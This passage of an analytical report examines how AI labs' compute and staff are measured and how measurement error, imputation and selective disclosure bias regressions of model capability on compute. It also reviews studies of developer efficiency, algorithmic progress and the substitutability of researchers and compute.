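| OpenAI | Company: 1.9 gigawatts at end of 2025. Press: $16.3bn on cloud computing in 2025. Estimate: 1.74m | Press and market-research headcounts, about a factor of two apart |
| Anthropic | Filing: $8.9bn on compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026. Press: $4.1bn on R&D compute in 2025. Estimate: 1.19m | Press: $6.6m revenue per employee |
| Google DeepMind | Filing: $16.8bn in 2025 for a cost line that is mostly shared AI research. Estimate: 1.58m | Filing: part of the same cost line |
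| Meta | Company: a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024. Estimate: 1.00m | Company: promise of the most compute per researcher, without a number |
| SpaceXAI | Filing: rents capacity to Anthropic, at first for $1.25bn a month. Estimate: 0.62m | – |
| DeepSeek | Company: 2.8m chip-hours for the final run of its V3 model in 2024 | Company: author lists of technical reports |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Company: size and training data of open models | Company: author lists of technical reports |
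| Z.ai | Filing: $183m on R&D compute, first half of 2025 | Filing: $72m staff costs, same period |
| MiniMax | Filing: $142m on R&D compute, first three quarters of 2025 | Filing: $48m staff costs, same period |

Hardly any two rows measure the same thing over the same period. DeepSeek's figure covers one final training run and excludes the research behind it, while Z.ai's covers R&D as a whole. Z.ai and MiniMax have the best breakdowns of compute and staff because both published the figures in their Hong Kong prospectuses.

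Stock-market listings have become the main source of better data. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned listing, became public on 26 October. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Parekh expects it to list in 2027. Public information about OpenAI's finances has meanwhile come from newspapers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cites a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion. American rules require a company to publish its prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

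Companies write prospectuses for investors, who care more about the total compute bill than about how many chips ran experiments. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to record a more useful number, the compute they used in training, and to show the record to regulators on request, but it does not require them to publish it.

### Random error shrinks the coefficient

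Errors in estimates of labs' compute bias a regression of capability on compute, even when the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The errors make compute appear to vary more across labs than it did, while capability responds only to the real variation, so the regression tends to underestimate compute's effect.

Let x be the true logarithm of compute and u the error, so that the analyst records x + u. With one input, the slope of a regression is the covariance of recorded compute with capability, divided by the variance of recorded compute. An error unrelated to everything else leaves the covariance alone but adds to the variance. If the true coefficient is b, the estimate tends towards:

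b × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

If errors in the compute estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (a factor of two) and the labs' true compute has a standard deviation of 0.7 (a factor of five), the estimated coefficient will be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of its true value. Developer and period effects protect the comparison from hidden advantages, but they also remove much of the variation in true compute. If they leave a standard deviation of 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or 31%. A true value of 4.5 points per doubling would then be estimated as 1.4, compared with 3.8 in the first case.

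The leading labs are closer to the second case. By Epoch AI's median estimates, compute grew 4.5-fold at OpenAI in 2025, 5.7-fold at Anthropic and 3.8-fold at Google DeepMind. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.09. If the errors in the estimates for the start and end of the year are independent, Epoch AI's intervals imply an error of 0.1 to 0.2 in each growth rate. DeepMind's compute could then have grown from 1.7-fold to eightfold, so we can't tell which of the three labs expanded its compute fastest.

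Errors that stay constant for a developer over time do less damage, because the developer effect removes them. If half the variance of the error in the example is of this kind, the fraction of the true coefficient that survives in the estimate rises from 31% to 47%.

When a regression includes two inputs, measurement error in one can shift part of its effect onto the other. Suppose that doubling compute adds 4.5 points and doubling staff adds nothing, but labs that expand one tend to expand the other, with a correlation of 0.7. Both inputs have a spread of 0.2, and staff is measured perfectly while compute is measured with an error of 0.3. The regression then attributes 0.8 points to a doubling of compute and 2.6 to a doubling of staff, because staff numbers correlate more closely with each lab's true compute than the compute measurements do. An analyst who finds that staff matters more than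 compute should therefore check which of the two is better measured.

### Filled-in values carry the assumptions that produced them

When a lab publishes nothing, analysts usually impute a value by estimating it from other evidence. Even the best available estimate for that lab may be a poor data point in a regression.

Google's finance chief, for example, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumed that Google DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of the total. Google gave no split for 2024, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the 2025 share, with a wider range and a median of about 44%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's estimated compute growth therefore almost entirely reflects growth in Google's total compute. If Google moved a large block of chips to DeepMind in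 2025 and better models followed, the regression would include the better models but not the extra compute.

The estimates of Anthropic's compute for 2024 and 2025 use different methods. The 2025 figure is based on power capacity, which an OpenAI memo to investors put at 1.4 gigawatts, while the 2024 figure is based on press reports of cloud spending. When Epoch AI applied both methods to OpenAI, the results agreed closely for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the spending method gave 506,000 H100 equivalents and the power method 384,000. If the 2024 gap was proportionally the same for Anthropic, using the power method for both years would raise its estimated compute growth in 2025 from 5.7-fold to 7.5-fold. The evidence for 2025 also conflicts. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity according to the memo, but 42% of its cloud spending according to press reports.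 Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year or cost less per chip.

Some estimates fill gaps in one lab's data with assumptions about another. Epoch AI uses the mix of Nvidia chips from its OpenAI model in its Anthropic estimate, and supports its figure for DeepMind partly by noting that Google could afford as much compute as OpenAI. These inferences are reasonable, but they make the labs look more alike than they may be, and a panel analysis relies only on differences between labs. They also mean that a wrong assumption about OpenAI's chips distorts the estimates for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

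Assuming a fixed share is the simplest way to fill a gap in the data, but often the worst. An analyst who knew OpenAI's total cloud bill and assumed that R&D always took 74% of it would conclude that R&D spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, while the reported figures show a 1.6-fold rise. Estimating staff as a fixed number of people per dollar of compute would be even worse, because the two inputs would then always change in exact proportion.

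Estimating missing compute figures from a product's success risks circular reasoning. Denain and Wu considered their estimate for Hailuo 02 reasonable partly because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the products that matter to them. This does no harm for their purpose, which was to split one company's budget roughly. But in a regression of success on compute, compute figures inferred from success would help create the relationship the analyst wanted to measure.

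Imputing missing values can leave the coefficient unbiased if each imputed value is the correct average for labs with the same measured characteristics and the remaining error is unrelated to their capability. Even then, the estimate may look more precise than it is, because the regression treats guesses as observations. Running it many times with values drawn from the whole range, as Denain and Wu did for training costs, at least shows how much the answer depends on the guess.

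### Silence that depends on strategy or success

Companies have reasons for choosing much of what they disclose. OpenAI gave its power capacity for three years running, which makes it the best-documented of the leading labs on this measure. It also had an interest in the comparison, because it used its lead in compute as a selling point, according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave the construction cost of its first two Colossus II clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The public version left this out, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

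Labs' choices about what to disclose bias a regression when they depend on how well a lab did with the resources it had. If labs withheld figures only because their compute was large, the analyst would lose data and precision, but the relation estimated from the remaining labs would still be correct.

In a hypothetical group of four labs, each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points. Two labs double their compute once and two double it twice. In each pair, good luck adds 3 points to one lab's gain and bad luck takes 3 points from the other's. The first pair gains 7.5 and 1.5 points, and the second pair gains 12 and 6. The averages are 4.5 and 9, so an analyst correctly estimates 4.5 points per doubling. If labs that gained less than 5 points don't report their results, the unlucky lab in the first pair drops out. The averages become 7.5 and 9, and the estimate falls to 1.5 points per doubling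 because the only lab still reporting from the pair with less compute was lucky.

Other motives can push the estimate up. A lab that did badly despite using a lot of compute may prefer not to say how much it used, so the published data omit cases where compute failed to help. Outsiders rarely know which motive a lab had, so they can't determine the size or direction of the bias from those data. Developer effects help correct for a lab's permanent habits, but not for a company that publishes only in good years.

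Developers are disclosing less, which already affects the data on training compute. Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, and the largest training run it can name is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers of open models still publish model sizes and amounts of training data, so outsiders can work out the compute. If a panel drops observations with missing values, its data for the most recent years therefore come increasingly from open developers, and the period effects for those years reflect these developers' progress more than the leading labs'.

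## How much of the difference between models compute explains

The largest comparison of developers, by Mertens and colleagues, tests only compute, because outsiders have almost no comparable figures for staff or AI tool use. They took most of their 809 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and added closed models from other sources. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no record of how much compute this takes.

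For most models, the researchers estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. They corrected the MMLU-Pro scores for lucky guesses and converted each score y to its logit, ln(y / (1 − y)). The logit is 0 at a score of 50%, and it straightens the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as compute grows.

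The regression predicts the logit from the base-10 logarithm of compute, plus the period and developer effects. Ten developers have their own effect: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (then called xAI), 01.AI and Nvidia. The rest fall into three groups by size, with the small developers as the baseline. The ten named developers made only 122 of the 809 models. Many of the others are modified versions of the same open models, so the data contain less independent evidence than 809 separately developed models would.

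### Dividing the credit

A tenfold increase in compute raises the logit by 0.789, enough to take a model's score from 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and period effects together account for about 21%, most of it from developers. The remaining 47% is unexplained.

These percentages come from a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit among overlapping explanations. For example, compute alone might explain 40% of the variation, developer identity alone 26%, and both together 50%. The two overlap because some developers mostly train large models. Compute gets 40 points if it enters the regression first, but only 24 if it enters after developer identity. The decomposition averages the two results, giving compute 32 points and developer identity 18. The real calculation averages over every possible order of compute, period and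 developer. This splits the overlap even-handedly, but it can't determine whether a company's models did well because they were large or because the company also had better data.

The split also depends on how widely compute varies. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th, a far wider gap than that between today's leading labs. Among the 122 models from the named developers, compute's share was 45%. When the researchers divided those models by size into two halves, which narrowed the range of compute within each, the developers' share reached 34% in one half.

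### From an effect to a compute factor

A developer effect of 1.4 logits means little on its own. The compute factor M converts it into the multiple of training compute that would raise the logit by the same amount. If β is the slope on compute, c is a model's compute and δ is the effect of a period, developer or model, then:

β log₁₀(M × c) = β log₁₀ c + δ

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so β log₁₀ M = δ, and therefore:

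M = 10^(δ/β)

For the last period, δ is 0.692, which gives the factor of 7.5 for shared progress. Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10 to that power is about 60, so Microsoft's models scored as well as a small developer's models would have with about 60 times the compute. Nvidia's factor is about the same. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3 is the lowest of the ten.

Mertens and colleagues call these differences between developers "secret sauce", but models from the same developer differ almost as much. After adjusting for compute, developer and period, they found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. That gap equals about 1.3 logits, whereas doubling compute adds 0.24. Comparing one model from each of two labs is therefore weak evidence of which lab is more efficient.

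### How far the factors move

Because the slope is in the exponent, halving it squares the compute factor. The study's regressions on different samples show how much this matters. The last column of this table converts each factor to a yearly rate, using 1.6 years as the time between the midpoints of the first and last periods.

| Sample | Models | Logits per tenfold compute | Last-period effect | Shared-progress factor | Per year |
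|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Ten named developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 | 11 |

In the second and third rows, the last-period effect is too small relative to its standard error to distinguish from zero. The larger models have by far the highest factor, partly because their slope is shallow. This pattern could come from methods that work better at large scale, or from errors in the compute estimates, which flatten the slope and are probably largest for big closed models.

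The timing of the shared progress is also odd, because all the measured progress had happened by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024. That period has an effect of 0.702, slightly above the last period's 0.692. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found something similar with a different method. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. On MMLU-Pro this limit barely moved between mid-2024 and March 2025, while on hard maths problems it kept rising. They used the same leaderboard, so their result supports the statistical method more than the data.

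The developer effects are even less certain, especially for the leading labs. Anthropic's is 0.740 with a standard error of 0.663, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 2.04. With the slope held fixed, Anthropic's compute factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to 385. Small developers' models used far less compute than Anthropic's, so the regression must extrapolate far to predict what a small developer would have scored at Anthropic's scale. A small error in the slope therefore causes a large error in the developer effect.

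Even the ranking of developers depends on the sample. Microsoft appears seven times as efficient as Anthropic across all models, but Anthropic appears almost twice as efficient as Microsoft among the larger ones. Nvidia appears the most efficient in the full sample, yet among the larger models every other named developer appears at least 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. A gap that large can't be a realistic measure of Nvidia's methods. It more likely reflects a shallow slope and very few large Nvidia models.

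Mertens and colleagues tested several other choices. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth time trend left the developer effects and the Shapley split almost unchanged, which makes it unlikely that some companies look efficient merely because they released models late in a period. Changing the shape of the S-curve or the list of named developers also made little difference. Using hard maths problems instead of MMLU-Pro raised the factor for shared progress from 7.5 to 11, and the spread between models from the same developer from 41-fold to 186-fold. These checks support the broad finding that developers differ in efficiency, but they don't address the instability across small and large models or the possibility that labs with better methods chose to use more compute.

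### The claim about the frontier

According to the study, compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The evidence is a comparison of two models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 logits, while estimated compute rose about 5,000-fold, from 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ operations. The regression divides the gain as follows:

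| Source of the gain | Logits |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's developer effect minus Meta's | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to the two models | −1.3 |

By this account, compute alone explains more than 100% of the gain. The figure of 80–90% comes from a different calculation, in which compute contributes 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations, but starting at 10²¹ would give roughly 62% and 84%. Calculating compute's share of the gain from one model to another avoids this arbitrary choice.

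Separating the contribution of compute from the model-specific effect still requires accurate compute figures for both models. GPT-4.5's figure appears to come from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models, because GPT-4.5 drops out of the analysis when the researchers exclude that site's numbers. The estimate is 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI can name. An overestimate would raise the contribution of compute and lower the model-specific effect by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. There is some sign of an overestimate in the coefficients, since GPT-4.5 scored as if it had used about a quarter of its estimated compute. If it had used only as much as Grok 4, compute would still account for most of the gain, 2.2 of the 2.5 logits.

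The choice of models is harder to defend. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, within the study's first period. Mertens and colleagues do not explain why they start from Llama 2 instead. As a result, part of the progress they measure is the gap between an open model and the leading model of the time. Starting from GPT-4 would shrink both the gain in score and the growth in compute, so the share explained by compute could rise or fall.

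GPT-4.5 was not the most capable model of the last period either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it at 2.09 on its capability scale, below OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 at 2.28. In that paper, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, their estimate of how much frontier progress depended on compute fell, although compute remained the largest factor.

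The study repeats its analysis without the outside estimates to address doubts about them. DeepSeek V3 is then the final model, and compute still appears to be the main source of progress. But the study's figure for V3, 10²⁵·⁸ operations, is physically impossible. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for the run, and its chips perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total can't have exceeded about 2 × 10²⁵, a third of the study's figure.

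The formula for compute probably caused the error. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting all of them overstates its compute 18-fold. With the correct count, compute's contribution falls from 1.5 logits to about 0.5. The two models' scores imply a total gain of 1.8 logits, so compute would explain roughly a quarter of the progress from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V3. This correction is rough, because fixing the data would also change the slope and because the parts of the study's own breakdown sum to 1.2 logits, not the 2.5 it gives as the total.

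Mertens and colleagues find that methods matter more away from the frontier. Among the named developers, the compute used by the smallest training run to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the study period. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, it was almost 8,000-fold, although searching for the single most efficient model also tends to select models with lucky scores or underestimated compute.

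### What a developer effect contains

Since the regression has no measure of staff, a company that employed excellent researchers throughout the period would have a high developer effect. If it hired them halfway through, much of the benefit would appear as unexplained variation between its models.

Better data also raises the developer effect, as does research compute, which the study doesn't count. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one can raise it too, because the developer benefits from the larger model's compute but the formula counts only the compute used to train the small model.

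MMLU-Pro probably obscures some of this work. Zhang and colleagues compared models fresh from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, with the best models after further training. The pretrained models came close to the best models on MMLU-Pro but were far behind on hard maths problems and following instructions. A lab that assigned most of its researchers to the later stages of training could therefore improve its models considerably without gaining much on MMLU-Pro.

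The slope on compute may also include the effects of other inputs, or miss part of compute's own effect, so a large share for compute doesn't mean that researchers account for only the rest. Whitfill illustrates how large this problem could be with an older study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which pooled models released between 2012 and 2023. The exponent describing how error falls with more data was about 0.04 in the pooled data, compared with about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the training method stays the same. The rate of algorithmic progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the lower value would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of their models.

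### Comparing models from the same family

Developers often train several sizes of a model with nearly the same data and methods. Differences in capability within such a family mostly reflect compute, so an analyst can use them to estimate how much capability rises with compute. This estimate doesn't depend on which companies could afford large training runs. The analyst can then use it to subtract compute's contribution from the capability of other developers' models.

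*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this method to three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. Its formula is capability = k ln(compute) + b, where k is the slope and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. As with the compute factor, dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the yearly gain in efficiency, about sixfold.

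The slope within families is noticeably lower than the slope across all models. The two models that anchor the public Epoch Capabilities Index are 20 points apart on the index and 0.68 to 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. Converted to index points, the Llama slope is about 3 points per doubling of compute, compared with the 4.5 points Cunningham and colleagues found across all models. The higher figure probably includes some of the benefit of better methods, because models with more compute also tend to be newer.

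*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured how METR's time horizon rose with compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope fitted both families well, explaining 95% of the variation within them after an adjustment for how efficiently each model divided its compute between parameters and data. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling compute made the time horizon about 1.4 times as long. The cross-model slope for the index is twice as high, at about 0.9, when converted to time horizons.

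If the family slopes are right, regressions across developers may overstate what a lab gains from extra compute by half or more. But the evidence is imprecise and comes from a few open families made by two companies. The slope was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and using the lower slope raises the estimated efficiency gain from 4-fold to about 20-fold a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper doesn't find a reason for the difference. Its range for the yearly gain, including statistical uncertainty, is 1-fold to 50-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

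### Why estimates of yearly progress disagree

Several well-known estimates look similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, in which the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Ho's pooled estimate is about threefold a year, and the 7.5-fold shared progress in the secret sauce study works out at 3.5-fold a year. Other estimates are much higher or lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a tenfold figure for all stages of training from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold.

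The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate follows the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute, and it includes training after the initial stage. Gundlach's holds the amount of data and model size fixed. Ho's covers only the initial stage of training, over an earlier decade. A panel of developers should produce a lower figure for shared progress than MIRI's, because the panel's period effect measures the average model, while MIRI's figure includes some of the advantage specific to the developer of the most compute-efficient model.

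A more basic difficulty is that some methods, such as the transformer, save proportionally more compute at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for Ho's estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of those years. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold, because some overlapped.

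They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The large exception was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to the transformer. Prediction error above the minimum that no model can beat fell faster with compute for the transformer (in proportion to compute to the power −0.093) than for the LSTM (−0.067).

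To match the transformer's error, the LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the innovations together give a 3,360-fold gain, much closer to Ho's figure. Two of them account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The extrapolation is long, since the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even when the curves still match the experiments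 at 10¹⁶ operations.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on which baseline the analyst uses. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but using the same methods. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero.

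The same problem affects comparisons between developers. Suppose two labs adopt the transformer on the same day, and one has 100 times as much compute. The larger lab's efficiency gain is about six times as great. A regression with the same period effect for every lab attributes this extra gain to compute, although it depended on both compute and the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods add nothing while A exceeds T.

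They also point out that the causation may run the other way. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might find more methods that help at a fixed scale, and the past pattern would be a poor guide to how much progress ideas alone could produce.

Researchers can use a panel to test for scale dependence by letting the slope on compute change over time. If new methods help large models more than small ones, the slope should become steeper. Mertens and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80 for their three periods. They found no statistically significant change, but the increase of 0.16 from the first period to the last had a standard error of 0.19. The true slope could have fallen or nearly doubled, so 809 models were too few to determine whether the value of compute depended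 on the methods available at the time.

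## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research

Suppose every experiment at a lab needs one researcher and one block of chips. With 100 of each, the lab runs 100 experiments. It would run none if it lost all its researchers or all its chips, so each input appears to be responsible for the whole output. But doubling only one input would add no experiments, which makes that input appear to contribute nothing. Even with perfect data, there is no correct way to divide credit for this lab's output between staff and compute.

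The panel regression assumes this case doesn't occur. It adds a term for the logarithm of compute to a term for the logarithm of staff, so doubling the staff adds the same number of points however much compute the lab has. Tadepalli's formula for software progress, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, makes the same assumption.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how readily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs, which is why economists call it the constant-elasticity (CES) production function:

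F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. As σ grows without limit, F approaches the weighted sum γK + (1 − γ)L, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form K^γ × L^(1−γ), which the panel regression assumes. As σ approaches 0, F approaches the smaller of K and L, as in the lab that needs one researcher per block of chips.

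The table shows how many times research effort multiplies when a lab adds labour but no compute, if the two start with equal weight.

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| Infinite | 1.50 | 5.5 | 501 | None |

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and one of 2 give almost the same result when labour doubles. Labs whose mix of inputs changes only modestly therefore provide little evidence about σ, even though its value greatly affects what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

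If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress with fixed compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates that with a σ of 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing, and equal weights on labour and compute, even unlimited labour would make progress only about six times as fast. Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they count extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones. They also tend to cover short periods, before firms have reorganised to use whatever has become plentiful. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times or higher. This range is a judgement about what researchers could do with more time to think, since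 none of these estimates uses data from AI labs.

### Inferring σ from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI labs themselves. Their panel covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one lab in one year. (The years they list for each lab add up to only 25.)

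Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that replace researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In their model, the quality of methods A improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is the combined research input from researchers and compute. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better methods also let the same chips run more AI researchers. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, fixed research compute limits F, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

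Their estimate uses no measure of capability or research progress. It starts from the assumption that a lab chooses its staff H and research compute K to reach a given level of research effort as cheaply as possible. If an employee costs w and a unit of compute costs r, the last dollar spent on each must add the same amount of research effort:

(∂F/∂H) / w = (∂F/∂K) / r

Otherwise the lab could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. Working out the two derivatives for the CES function gives:

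w/r = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (K/H)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

So σ is the slope of a regression of compute per employee on the price of an employee relative to compute. If that relative price doubles, compute per employee stays the same when σ is 0 and doubles when σ is 1. The method uses the mix of inputs that labs bought to infer what they could achieve with a different mix, so it works only if the labs knew how well one input replaces the other and could buy accordingly.

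Headcounts came from PitchBook, a market-data company, and include staff who do no research. Pay data came from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps using job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each lab was probably using. No lab published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every lab in every year.

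### Substitutes in one model, complements in the other

When this regression includes a separate effect for each developer, the estimate of σ is 2.58. If that is right, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and a lab would use six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which research needs experiments close to the scale of the largest models. A lab can run E = x × K_res/K_tra of these, where K_res is research compute, K_tra is training compute, and x measures how far the lab can rely on smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K in the production function leads to:

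ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra

The estimated σ is now −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements.

Labs' spending can support either answer, depending on whether the price is measured per unit of compute or per frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and labs shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. But training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so each frontier experiment became more expensive relative to an employee. By that measure, labs spent more on an input as its price rose, which is what buyers do when they can't replace it.

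Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on different samples and with different methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Test | Observations | σ, compute model | σ, frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
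| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.893 (0.103) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They also calculated wider standard errors that allow for their guesses about the data. These give 95% intervals of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute model and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-experiment model. The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of model affects the estimate more than the errors these intervals allow for.

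The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the estimate of 0.893 is below 1 and would make compute and labour mild complements instead of substitutes. The adjustment seems to come from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued that better algorithms make each chip more useful for research, so the price of effective compute had fallen even faster than rental prices. Whitfill agreed, assumed that algorithmic efficiency A doubles every eight months, multiplied the relative price w/r by A, and got the same estimate.

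This correction looks incomplete. If better algorithms make a lab's chips A times as productive, they lower the price of effective compute and also raise the amount the lab has. Cost minimisation then gives:

ln(AK/H) = σ ln(Aw/r) + constant

Whitfill's reply puts A only on the right side of the equation, and the paper's note on the 0.893 estimate mentions only a change to compute prices. Leaving A out of the left side makes σ too low. If everything had grown at steady rates, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.893 would together imply that relative wages rose about 1.7-fold a year and compute per employee about fourfold. Including A on both sides would then give a σ of about 1.5. This rough calculation suggests that the adjustment weakens the case that researchers and compute are substitutes but does not reverse it.

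### Why research compute adds no information

Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, their measure of research compute per employee is:

ln(K_res/H) = ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H

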